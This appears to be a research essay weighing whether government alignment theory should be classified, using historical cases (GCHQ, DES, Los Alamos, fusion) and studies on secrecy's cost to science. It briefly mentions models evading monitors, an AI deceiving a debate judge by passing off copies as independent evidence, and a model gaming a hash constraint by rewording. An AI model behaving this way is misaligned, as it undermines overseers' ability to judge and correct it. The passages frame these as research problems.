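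The outsiders used those years to build a theory. Nearly all the later advances Cocks lists were other people's work. In 1978 Merkle and Hellman published a method based on a different hard problem, which GCHQ had not thought of, and Adi Shamir broke it in 1982. Two years later Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to prove that breaking a cipher is as hard as solving a known mathematical problem, the kind of guarantee Williamson had wanted. Others found methods that needed much shorter keys, and ways to attack mathematically sound systems that users had set up carelessly.

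Ellis and Diffie had met by 1982, according to Bomgardner, after Ellis put off several requests. They went to a pub in Cheltenham. Diffie asked how Ellis had come to invent the method, and Ellis, who had already denied being a cryptographer, replied that Diffie had invented it. Few people were better placed to help each other, but Ellis afterwards reported to GCHQ that he had learned a little and given away practically nothing.

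GCHQ did have one advantage over universities. Cocks told Chalkdust that its staff would present half-baked ideas they couldn't make work, because they didn't mind who found the answer, whereas academics don't do this in seminars. A closed government theory team could build the same habit, but alignment researchers would gain less from it than an academic number theorist would, because they already have a place to post half-finished ideas.

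Ellis, working mostly alone at GCHQ, took the hardest conceptual step, which was to doubt that secure communication needed a shared secret. This is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent original theory. GCHQ was much weaker at finding the right person to continue the work, noticing the related idea of signatures and finding out which methods were safe. Its mathematicians also gave up public credit. Cocks waited 24 years for his, and Ellis died a month before the announcement.

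### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s, a team of about ten people at IBM designed a cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by a member of the team, disclosed that by 1974 they knew about a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, which outsiders did not publish until around 1990.

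The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES repeatedly flips message bits wherever the secret key has a 1. Both messages in a pair undergo the same flips, so the difference between them stays the same, and the attacker can follow it without knowing the key. DES then replaces groups of bits using fixed tables, and some input differences produce a particular output difference unusually often. In one table, a certain input difference led to the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, four times as many as an even spread would give. An attacker can work out parts of the key by following likely differences through all 16 rounds of DES.

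IBM chose the tables in DES to make long chains of likely differences rare. Eli Biham and Shamir later published their best attack on DES, which needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages (more than a quadrillion bytes), all encrypted on the victim's machine, so the cipher was safe from it in practice.

IBM published the cipher but, after talks with the NSA, kept the reasons for its design secret. Explaining the tables' purpose would have revealed the attack, which worked on many other ciphers. The secrecy made many people suspect that the tables contained a hidden weakness, and they could not check IBM's reasons until Biham and Shamir found the attack themselves.

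In this case the closed group used its discovery well. The team knew the attack and had a precise goal, to choose tables that resisted it, which took skill but no further help from others. But the secrecy hurt cipher designers outside the group. The Japanese company NTT designed the FEAL cipher without knowing about the attack, and independent researchers broke versions of it with differential methods in 1988 and 1990.

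DES was less well protected against linear cryptanalysis, an attack that Mitsuru Matsui, a researcher at Mitsubishi, published in 1993. The attack needs about 2⁴³ messages, but the attacker does not have to choose them. It exploits places where a table's output is close to a simple sum of its input bits. The IBM team had partly guarded against this with a rule, listed by Coppersmith, that no single output bit should come too close to such a sum. The rule did not cover combinations of several output bits, which Matsui's attack used.

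A government theory team might face the same choice as IBM. If it discovered how models can evade a common type of monitor, it could protect the government's own systems and tell nobody. Every company that relied on the monitor would then be vulnerable without knowing it, as NTT was.

### Compartmentalisation at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves wanted scientists on the atomic bomb project to know only what their own tasks required. This caused trouble before the Los Alamos laboratory had properly opened. In March 1943, Robert Oppenheimer proposed a three-week conference to Fermi because information had been so compartmentalised that a leisurely discussion would be worth the time (Oppenheimer (1943), *Oppenheimer's Invitation to Fermi*). His deputy, Edward Condon, resigned in April, partly because he thought the policy would cut the laboratory off from other sites whose work it depended on.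 According to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, Condon told Oppenheimer that the policy amounted to working "with three hands tied behind your back".

In May Oppenheimer began a weekly colloquium, suggested by Hans Bethe, where scientists heard about the whole laboratory's work. Groves called it a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the project would also understand why it had to stay secret. As a compromise, scientists could attend but technicians could not, and nobody could discuss engineering details from other sites or the schedules for producing bomb material. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* notes that Los Alamos vitally needed this information.

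Free discussion inside the laboratory helped with the hardest design problem, crushing a ball of plutonium evenly with explosives. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had studied explosions for the armed forces, visited in the autumn of 1943 and showed that a much more violent implosion would work better. James Tuck, a British physicist, suggested shaping the explosives like lenses to focus the blast. Both men drew on knowledge from other military work, which they might never have applied to this problem if the project had been strictly compartmentalised.

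Richard Feynman supervised a group of young army technicians who did calculations without knowing what the numbers were for until Oppenheimer got permission to tell them. In a talk he gave in the 1970s, Feynman recalled that they had solved three problems in the nine months before they were told and nine in the three months after. He may have tidied up the figures, and the technicians had also found a way to run several problems at once, but he said they came up with improvements like this themselves once they understood the work.

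The best-known estimate of how long compartmentalisation delayed the atomic bomb came from Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to see that such a bomb was possible. In December 1945, he told a Senate committee that the delay was 18 months, as Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. He argued that American scientists should have realised by autumn 1940 that they could separate enough light uranium for a bomb, but had not because nobody was allowed to put the separate findings together. British scientists, who could share their results, reached that conclusion first and told the US government in mid-1941.

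Other evidence supports part of this. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, received the British findings and locked them in his safe without showing them to the other members. They found out only when the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain that summer to ask why nobody had replied.

Szilard's 18-month figure is still a guess, and he had fought with Groves for years. From 1942 the slowest part of the project was producing uranium and plutonium in huge factories, and better communication among theorists could not have made building them much faster. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, likewise stresses that science was only one of many components the project needed. Szilard's argument is strongest for the years before 1942, when the government was deciding whether to build the factories at all.

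Secrecy also failed to prevent espionage, since Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the spies described earlier, both worked inside the project. Confining them to narrow tasks might have limited what they could steal, which is the best argument for Groves's policy, but it would also have limited everyone else's work.

### Recruiting for Los Alamos

Groves originally wanted the scientists to join the army. On 30 January 1943 Oppenheimer met several physicists at a New York hotel, among them Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, who were developing radar at MIT. Seidel's *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* describes how Bacher asked who would have final authority over the laboratory and was horrified by the answer. Rabi and Bacher argued that scientists under military orders would lose their independence, because a superior could settle a technical dispute by giving an order.

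Oppenheimer had been willing to wear a uniform, but he now warned that people who had already agreed to come might change their minds. Groves and James Conant, his scientific adviser, gave way in a letter of 25 February. The laboratory would be civilian until the dangerous large-scale work began, in January 1944 at the earliest, and its scientists would then become officers. Bacher joined and submitted a resignation that would take effect the day the laboratory became military. In a 1983 interview (the Nuclear Museum's *Robert Bacher's Interview*), he said that as far as he knew, Groves never raised the subject again. Rabi kept his job at MIT and advised Los Alamos part-time.

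Both men objected to taking orders about science, not to keeping secrets. Their refusal worked because the project needed them and Oppenheimer believed that others would follow. Alignment theorists whom a government badly wants could use the same leverage to get a written right to publish, if they ask before accepting a job.

Even after the compromise, only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit came to Los Alamos. The country was at war, and Conant and Groves had sent personal letters to persuade the reluctant. Some of the others were already doing war work, and some had employers who would not release them, so few of these cases show a dislike of secrecy. Felix Bloch came but soon left to work on radar. A peacetime project could not appeal to recruits as strongly, but it would compete with fewer urgent government jobs.

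Three conditions helped the secret laboratory succeed. It grew to around 2,000 people, including many of the world's best physicists, so a theorist there had plenty of qualified critics. Most of them feared that Germany would build a bomb first, or wanted the war to end, so they accepted restrictions they would have hated in peacetime. The physicists had also agreed on the goal before they arrived. They knew why a chain reaction should work, and the first full test, in July 1945, showed beyond doubt that they were right.

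### Secret fusion research and its release in 1958

Fusion reactors would produce energy by forcing light atomic nuclei together, as the sun does. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The plasma would quickly cool if it touched a wall, so researchers try to hold it with magnetic fields. Governments kept this work secret in the early 1950s, partly because the neutrons from a reactor could also produce material for bombs.

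The American, British and Soviet programmes began largely in isolation from each other. At Princeton, Lyman Spitzer designed the stellarator, a ring with external coils that twist the magnetic field. Tuck returned to Los Alamos to work on the pinch, in which a strong electric current squeezes the plasma. British scientists built pinch machines too. In Moscow, Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm proposed what became the tokamak, a ring with a strong magnetic field and a current running through the plasma.

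The secrecy began to weaken in April 1956, when Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic programme, gave a lecture at Harwell, Britain's atomic laboratory. He described Soviet pinch experiments in surprising detail. Some had produced neutrons, which can be a sign of fusion, but he warned that these came from instabilities in the plasma rather than its heat. Britain and the United States soon began exchanging their secret results. They declassified their fusion research just before a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958, where the Soviet Union also presented its work.

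The delegates found that they had been duplicating each other's research. All three countries had built pinches, and all had found that the plasma escaped from the magnetic field. Americans and Russians had each invented the magnetic mirror, a tube whose stronger field at the ends reflects particles back inside. The theorists' work matched even more closely. Martin Kruskal at Princeton and Vitaly Shafranov in Moscow had independently calculated how much current a plasma ring can carry before it twists into a corkscrew, now called the Kruskal–Shafranov limit. Shafranov and Harold Grad in New York had each derived the equation for the balance of forces in such a ring, now called the Grad–Shafranov equation.

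Independent derivations are somewhat useful because two groups are less likely to make the same mistake, but the groups could have got the same reassurance by spending a week checking each other's papers. Nobody at Geneva was close to a working reactor, so the secrecy had protected very little.

Groups working in secret could still correct their own mistakes. In January 1958 the British announced that ZETA, a large pinch machine at Harwell, had probably achieved fusion, even though Kurchatov had publicly warned that neutrons could be misleading evidence of fusion. Basil Rose, a Harwell physicist outside the ZETA team, measured the neutrons' energies and found that they did not come from a uniformly hot plasma. The laboratory withdrew the claim in May.

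Fusion researchers still disputed some results after they began publishing openly. By 1968, the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich had reported that a tokamak called T-3 heated its plasma to about ten million degrees and held it far longer than Western machines could. American researchers doubted this because the Soviet measurements were indirect, and a few very fast electrons could have made the whole plasma look hot.

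Artsimovich invited a British team to check. They flew to Moscow in 1969 with about five tonnes of equipment and shone a laser through the plasma. Electrons scatter the light and shift its colour according to their speed, so the spread of colours reveals the temperature of the main body of electrons. The team confirmed the Soviet figures in a paper in *Nature* that November. Within months Princeton had converted its largest stellarator into a tokamak, and most of the field also switched to tokamaks.

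The British could do this during the Cold War because their government had declassified fusion research 11 years earlier. Soviet scientists had openly described early tokamaks in the meantime, but this persuaded few people in the West to build one. A direct test by people with no stake in the result then convinced outsiders to use the design.

Fusion was also less well understood than the bomb. Everyone agreed that it needed a hot, stable plasma, but no one knew enough plasma theory to say which machine would produce one. The secret programmes had hundreds of scientists between them and strong national rivalry to motivate them, but they progressed slowly until they could compare their failures.

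### How alignment theory compares

A government theory team would be closer in size to the group around Ellis than to Los Alamos. Oppenheimer could replace public discussion with a weekly colloquium because so many of the relevant experts already worked at Los Alamos. A team of ten cannot do that, and a government that tried to recruit most of the field into secret work would need people who may refuse to join.

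The goals of alignment theory are only partly defined. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture and the search for a better debate protocol resemble Ellis's problem after 1970, when he had a precise question and needed someone with the right mathematics. A secret team could make progress on such questions, especially now that it can give them to an AI model on a secure network and perhaps get an answer overnight, as Ellis did from Cocks. A model would have been less useful to Ellis before 1970, when everyone agreed there was no question to ask. Much of alignment theory is still at that earlier stage, because researchers disagree about what it would mean for a system to be trustworthy.

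Theorists on the bomb and on fusion could also eventually test their ideas, by detonating a bomb or measuring a plasma with a laser. Even cryptographers can see whether someone breaks a cipher. Alignment theorists often have no safe test, so they depend more on criticism from other people. Secrecy would therefore probably harm their work more than it harmed the work of physicists at Los Alamos, even with equally good colleagues. These cases cannot show how large that harm would be, and statistical studies of secrecy are better suited to measuring it.

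Today's rivalry, mainly between the United States and China, does not have the same effect on recruits. Many physicists in 1943 thought building the bomb quickly was the safest choice, whereas many AI researchers would prefer to slow down. A government could not count on researchers to tolerate secrecy as patiently as the physicists did under Groves, unless a war or a serious AI disaster changed people's minds.

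Fusion is probably the closest precedent for how rivals could treat alignment theory. The three governments gave up their fusion secrets while they were still enemies or competitors, once they saw that none of them was near a reactor and that the weapons risk was small, but they kept bomb designs secret. Governments could similarly publish general theorems about alignment and keep model weights and methods of attack secret. Some of the checking would be easier than it was in fusion, because a Chinese mathematician can check an American proof without flying in five tonnes of equipment. Checking that the proof applies to a particular secret model would still require access to that model.

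## Measured effects of secrecy and lost contact on research

Secrecy can keep a research team from reading outside work, and keep outsiders from correcting the team's mistakes or building on its results. A classified team can normally still read public papers and posts, but it loses most outside correction and nearly all outside follow-up. Economists have measured what happens when scientists lose access to foreign research and when outsiders cannot freely use a discovery. There is much less evidence on the loss of outside correction, which probably matters most to theorists.

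### Losing access to other people's research

The First World War separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and its allies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured part of the damage in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, using the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on incoming journals. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication, but in 1917 it took about 500 days. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Allied scientists then boycotted their German colleagues until 1926. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912 and none in 1920 or 1924.

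Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists in medicine, biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics from 1905 to 1930. They compared scientists in fields that had relied on the best research from the enemy side in World War I with those in fields that had relied on the best research from home. For example, 32% of American biochemists' prewar citations to leading research were to work from the enemy side, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year in leading journals, relative to the biologists.

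Losing access to the best research did the most harm. When Iaria and colleagues defined leading research as the top 1% of papers instead of the top 3%, the effect was at least twice as large. In a field like American biochemistry, a scientist's yearly chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell from about one in 1,000 to almost zero. The number of papers written also fell far more for productive scientists than for unproductive ones, which is a concern for a government that hopes to recruit outstanding theorists.

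The main weakness of the study is that the war disrupted science in many other ways. Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. They also found that scientists went on citing prewar research from the enemy side. This suggests that scientists cited less of the newer work because they had not seen it, since hostility would have reduced citations of older papers too. But by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war, and the affected scientists had still not caught up by 1930. Either the years of lost contact did lasting damage, perhaps to the training of students, or something else caused part of the decline.

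A classified team of theorists would avoid much of this loss, though its members might have to read public work late. If security staff copied public posts onto a secure network once a month, the average post would wait about 15 days, less than Harvard's readers waited for German chemistry in peacetime. That delay would probably do little harm.

Mathematics is a closer comparison for alignment theory, and the effect of contact there is less clear. Soviet and Western mathematicians worked largely apart until the Soviet Union collapsed, when more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated and many found jobs in the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that Americans who worked on subjects where the Soviets were strong published less afterwards, probably because they faced more competition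 while the number of university posts and journal pages hardly grew. Mathematics as a whole may still have gained from the newcomers' ideas, so a fall in some individuals' paper counts doesn't show that contact harmed the field.

Borjas and Doran's later work is more useful for recruiters. Iaria and colleagues cite it among studies which found that outstanding scientists raise the output of their co-authors, but apparently not that of others in their department. This is weak evidence against the idea that sharing a building can replace outside contact. A theorist considering a secret job should first ask which co-authors they would have to stop working with.

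### Stopping outsiders from building on a discovery

Two studies in biology looked at discoveries that outsiders knew about but could not freely use. One concerned mice engineered with techniques covered by DuPont's patents. Academics who wanted these mice had to buy costly licences and report their progress to the company every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). In 1998 and 1999, DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that reduced these requirements to a one-page form and a small fee.

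*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) linked 2,171 types of mice to the papers that first described them and counted how often later papers cited those papers. The agreements covered 130 of these mice. Compared with papers on the other mice, papers on these 130 gained about 30% more citations a year once the agreements had had time to take effect. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that.

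Most of the extra research came from newcomers. Citations of a mouse rose by 38% among senior scientists who had never cited it before, but by only 13% among those who had, an increase that could have been due to chance. The new papers also covered a wider range of subjects. In the published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) added that freer access had not reduced the creation of new mice.

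The sample of affected mice is small, and officials may have negotiated over them because demand was already growing. Murray and colleagues checked for this and found that, before the agreements, scientists cited these mice about as often as similar mice made with another technique.

The other study concerned human genes. The public Human Genome Project released its data within 24 hours of sequencing a gene. Its commercial rival, Celera, charged companies for its data and required them to negotiate a licence before selling anything based on it. These restrictions lasted two years at most, because the public project had itself sequenced all of Celera's genes by 2003. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera held with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera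 gene and 2.1 on each of the others. About 3% of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Because Celera's genes might have been less interesting, Williams also compared the same genes before and after the restrictions ended, and compared genes that Celera had held for longer and shorter periods. The estimated reduction in later research and products was still 20 to 30%. These estimates do not show that science would have been better off without Celera, because its competition may have sped up the public project.

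Both studies measure what the field loses when outsiders cannot build freely on a result, but the restrictions were much milder than classification. For example, anyone could view Celera's genes on its website. Suppose a team of ten theorists produces five good results a year, and outsiders would write four follow-up papers on each. If restrictions reduced follow-up papers by 25%, the field would lose five a year. Under complete secrecy it would lose all 20, except any that outsiders wrote after finding the same result themselves. Outsiders are more likely to rediscover a theorem than to independently create the same research mouse.

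The finding about newcomers probably applies best to theoretical alignment research. A secret team might keep its existing experts but lose the chance for an outsider to work on its problem, as Scott Aaronson did with one from the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

### Secret patents in the Second World War

Wartime patent secrecy was much closer to classification. The US Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, on roughly one application in 25, and lifted nearly all the remaining ones on 30 November 1945. Inventors who applied in 1940 therefore had to keep quiet much longer than those who applied in 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this difference to study the effect of long secrecy on later invention. The data included 6,353 secret applications that eventually became patents, but excluded the atomic bomb project. Gross compared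 secret patents with ordinary ones of the same type and year, then checked whether the early secret patents did worse by this comparison than the late ones.

Across the whole sample, long secrecy had no detectable effect on whether later patents cited an invention. It did reduce citations for inventors without government contracts for war research. Later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite their secret inventions from 1945 than those from 1940, after allowing for the comparison with ordinary patents. The difference came from patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. Gross concluded that secrecy had prevented a generation of follow-up inventions, but that people had not permanently forgotten the ideas.

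War contractors showed no such effect. They could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, and this may have been enough to keep the work going. A small theory team could not rely on the same solution, because the contractors belonged to an enormous research effort, while a cleared expert on debate might find no other outside their own office.

Secrecy also affected companies' patenting after the war. Gross estimated that, for companies without war research contracts, the chance of patenting in a field in 1946–1950 was about 20 percentage points lower if the government had made 75% of the company's wartime patent applications in that field secret, rather than 25%. Some of these companies may have continued the research without applying for patents. Theorists could respond to secrecy by moving to subjects on which they can publish.

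The study has several weaknesses as a guide to alignment theory. Patents did not list citations until 1947, so follow-up work from the war years is missing. Patent examiners added most of the citations, so a citation shows that two inventions were related but not that one inventor had learned from the other. Secrecy orders also stopped companies from selling their inventions. For example, hardly any of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in Du Pont's catalogues for 1944 and 1946. Some of the damage was therefore commercial and would not affect a theorist with no product to sell.

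The orders did keep technology secret. Gross found that new technical words from secret patents became more common in books, relative to those from other patents, only from 1945. The orders were also fairly short. They added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent on applications from 1940 and 1941, while a classified theorem can stay secret for ten years by default. Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues found a similar loss of follow-up inventions from peacetime orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951.

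### Losing outside correction

None of these studies counted mistakes. Iaria and colleagues come closest to measuring how scientists correct one another, because the scientists they followed lost conferences and letters as well as journals. But these losses happened at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in output came from late journals rather than missing criticism.

This makes it hard to apply their estimate of one third to a classified team. If the whole decline came from late journals, a team that could still read everything would lose nothing. If it came mostly from missing criticism, the team could lose more than a third, because ten theorists in a secure office could argue only with each other and a few cleared visitors, while American biochemists could still argue with every other biochemist in the United States.

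Measuring the loss directly would require the same expert readers to count the serious errors in finished work by both isolated and connected theorists. No one seems to have done this for mathematics or alignment.

A government could not easily detect the damage in its own team either. The scientists in the 1905–1930 data published an average of 0.267 papers a year in leading journals, so ten of them would publish about 2.7 a year. A loss of one third would reduce that to 1.8. Such small numbers vary a lot by chance. If papers appeared at random around a steady average, a manager would need more than ten years of records to be reasonably sure that output had fallen. By then the government would have made many decisions based on the team's work.

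### When less contact helps

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that scientists can share results too freely. He simulated groups of scientists who chose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that might be slightly better. They could learn about the new method only by trying it or seeing the results of others who had. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled on a method faster, but chose the better one less often, than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results.

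The difference arises because a few unlucky early results can persuade a well-connected group to drop the new method, and after that nobody produces the evidence that would change their minds. In a 2010 paper Zollman gave the example of stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s, when it turned out to be right.

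In a simplified example, the old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 60%, though nobody knows this yet. Three researchers each try the new method once per round, and they give it up for good when failures outnumber successes in the results they have seen. If they share all their results, they all give up at the same time, but if they work separately, the method survives as long as one of them continues.

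| Chance that all three abandon the better method | Sharing every result | Working separately |
|---|---|---|
| After one round | 35% | 6% |
| Eventually | 54% | 30% |

In the first round, researchers who share results give up if at least two of their three trials fail, which happens with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4³ ≈ 35%. Researchers working separately all give up only if all three trials fail (0.4³ ≈ 6%). In the long run, a researcher working alone gives up with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so all three give up with probability (2/3)³ ≈ 30%. Anyone who continues will eventually have enough successes to convince the other two, if they can see the results.

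Separation is a disadvantage when the new method is worse than the old one. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, all researchers eventually abandon it, whether they work separately or together, but those who work separately take longer.

In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how general Zollman's result was by running the model with many different settings. They found that limited contact helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that the group was small, each scientist collected little data per round, and the two methods were close in quality. Otherwise the well-connected groups were about as accurate and reached an answer sooner. If each researcher in the example above ran 100 trials before sharing anything, the chance that failures would outnumber successes among all 300 trials would be well below 0.1%,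 so working separately would prevent almost no errors.

Alignment theory has few researchers and weak evidence, so it may well meet these conditions. This is a good reason to fund several independent teams, because otherwise a single discouraging counterexample could lead everyone to drop a promising idea.

Zollman's model is a poor argument for classifying one of several research teams. A classified team can read about every failure outside, so it may become discouraged along with everyone else. If it continues and succeeds, it can't tell the others. In Zollman's ring, by contrast, results travel in both directions, and news of a success eventually reaches the whole group. His simulated scientists also never misunderstand their own results, so the model leaves out the benefit of having someone else correct them.

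The empirical studies also show that both separation and contact can make research more varied. After 1914, research on the two sides of the war became less similar, but the scientists who had depended most on the other side produced less. Freer access to mice increased variety by bringing in newcomers who tried new subjects.

In the 2010 paper, Zollman also found that a group can share all its results and still keep testing alternatives if its members start with strong opinions. But when he combined strong opinions with limited contact, the group often disagreed for too long and failed to settle on the better method. A secret team led by a stubborn theorist would have both strong opinions and limited contact.

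## Arrangements that keep theorists in public discussion

Governments can pay for alignment theory without putting theorists in closed offices. They can give grants to outsiders, as UK AISI does through the Alignment Project. They can pay for half of a mathematician's working time, as GCHQ does at the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol. They can consult academics for a few weeks each summer, as American agencies do through the JASON group. They can also fund open posts at public laboratories or borrow university staff. Of these, only the Alignment Project was designed for alignment research, so much of the evidence on the other arrangements comes from mathematics and physics.

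| Arrangement | Who needs a clearance | Who reviews publications | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project grant | Nobody, as a general rule | Sometimes the funder, depending on the grant | Governments, companies and philanthropists, through the researcher's institution |
| Heilbronn fellowship | Every fellow | GCHQ for the secret half; no special review for the open half | GCHQ, through a university |
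| JASON membership | Members, for secret studies | The agency that ordered the study | Government agencies, through a contractor |
| Open post at a US national laboratory | Often nobody, but it varies by laboratory | The laboratory | The Department of Energy |
| Loan from a university | Depends on the post | The host agency, for work done there | The university, the agency or both |

### The Alignment Project

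UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government department joined later and helped bring the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this and wrote that it wanted to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies.

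Even the original £15 million was a lot for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. But the guaranteed part of Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution is about three times the Alignment Project's whole budget.

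The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Applicants could be of any nationality and did not have to move to Britain, so the fund was open to people who are ineligible for many government jobs because of citizenship and residence rules. The number of applications also suggests that governments can interest many researchers who don't yet work on alignment, although many of the applicants were probably experimentalists rather than theorists.

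UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven research areas. Five are mostly theoretical: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory*, which UK AISI posted on the Alignment Forum, breaks that area into problems a specialist could start on without official help.

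One problem is how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. If five independent sources are each wrong 20% of the time, the chance that all five are wrong is about 0.03% (0.2⁵). If all five copied the same document, the chance is still 20%. An AI system could make a judge overconfident by presenting copies as separate evidence, and some proofs about debate assume this does not happen.

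Another problem extends the team's work on unexploitable search. A developer could try to limit a model's freedom to choose among acceptable answers by requiring each answer to have a particular hash value, a short code computed from its text. The simplest version fails because the model can choose any acceptable answer and reword it until the code matches.

Several recipients are established academics from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying, among other things, what AI systems should remember and forget, since designers can control a system's memory in ways impossible with people. Ben Van Roy of Stanford is developing a general mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits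 $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects receive up to $165,000 a year each. UK AISI recommended that projects last six to 24 months, so it is too early to judge most of them by their results.

Alignment Project grants do not guarantee a right to publish. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the project, and that they should check before releasing results. Recipients own what they produce but give the fund a free worldwide licence to use it. UK AISI does not normally negotiate the funding agreement, so a theorist should ask about publication before accepting a grant.

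A grant is also less secure than a job. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, and it ends the agreement if the lead researcher moves to another university. Early in 2026, UK AISI wrote in *Our priority research areas* that it expected new applications in summer 2026, but it later thought a similar programme was unlikely that year. A theorist who had left a permanent post for a one-year grant could not have counted on a second.

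### Half-time secrecy at the Heilbronn Institute

GCHQ set up the Heilbronn Institute in 2005. Its research fellows spend half their time on secret mathematics for the agency and half on their own research. Their own research can be in any area of mathematics, and they publish it in the usual way. The institute's *Heilbronn Research Fellowships in Pure Mathematics, Data Science, and Quantum Computing* (2025) puts the number of fellows at around 50. Each has a desk in a university department as well as at the institute, and can mostly choose how to divide the week.

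Fellows must do the secret half of their work in secure rooms and may not discuss it elsewhere, "even in general terms", unless GCHQ gives explicit permission. They need Developed Vetting and may not visit some countries. If they lose their clearance, they can lose the fellowship. Only British citizens living in Britain can apply, though they may hold a second nationality. GCHQ has been more flexible in the past. *Heilbronn Research Fellows in Quantum Information*, an older job notice, mentions staff from the United States, Canada and Australia.

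Heilbronn fellows earn £46,982 to £53,753, including a £3,500 supplement for the unusual nature of the job. Their pay is well below UK AISI's lowest technical salary, but more than 100 people have taken the fellowships since 2005. An academic career probably attracts them more than the supplement does. The Heilbronn Institute's *Heilbronn Prize Fellow in Bath* (2025) advertised a post that leads to a permanent lectureship after three years of research, half of it secret.

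This record shows that good mathematicians will accept part-time secrecy if they can keep publishing. No one seems to have measured how much the secret work reduces what they publish, or whether it improves their published research by giving them new problems.

The arrangement works well in mathematics partly because a fellow's secret and public work can be unrelated. A fellow could work on codes for GCHQ and on the geometry of surfaces in public, with little danger of mixing them up. An alignment theorist would probably work on the same few problems in both settings, and would have to remember where each idea came from before mentioning it in a seminar.

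A mathematician who does secret work part-time can also lose the goodwill of colleagues. After the Snowden leaks, Leinster argued in *Should mathematicians cooperate with GCHQ?* (2014) that mathematicians could refuse to work for the agency and that heads of department could refuse staff leave to do so. The institute has continued to recruit, but a theorist who depends on informal help from other researchers has more to lose from such a dispute than one who works alone.

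### JASON's part-time advisers

JASON, a group of about 50 academics, has advised the US government since around 1960. It began with physics problems and later took up other subjects, including AI, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon’s Independent Science Research Group, the Jasons, Is Set to Disband*. Members keep their university jobs and meet for several weeks each summer to work on questions from government agencies. They have security clearances, and much of their work is secret, but agencies have released many of their reports.

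In 1995 a JASON study concluded that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions, which helped persuade Bill Clinton to support a complete test ban. In 2019 the National Science Foundation asked JASON about foreign influence in universities, and the group publicly recommended keeping the principles of Directive 189, the policy that leaves most fundamental research unrestricted.

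Something similar could reduce one of Daniel Kokotajlo's worries about a secret AGI project, that too few people would check its safety. In the earlier example, 30 insiders with a 1% chance each of spotting a fatal flaw would catch it 26% of the time. If another 50 part-time advisers read the same documents, the chance would rise to 55% (1 − 0.99⁸⁰). The advisers would also depend less on the project for their careers than its own staff would. A few weeks a year is enough time to criticise a safety argument but probably not to develop a new theory.

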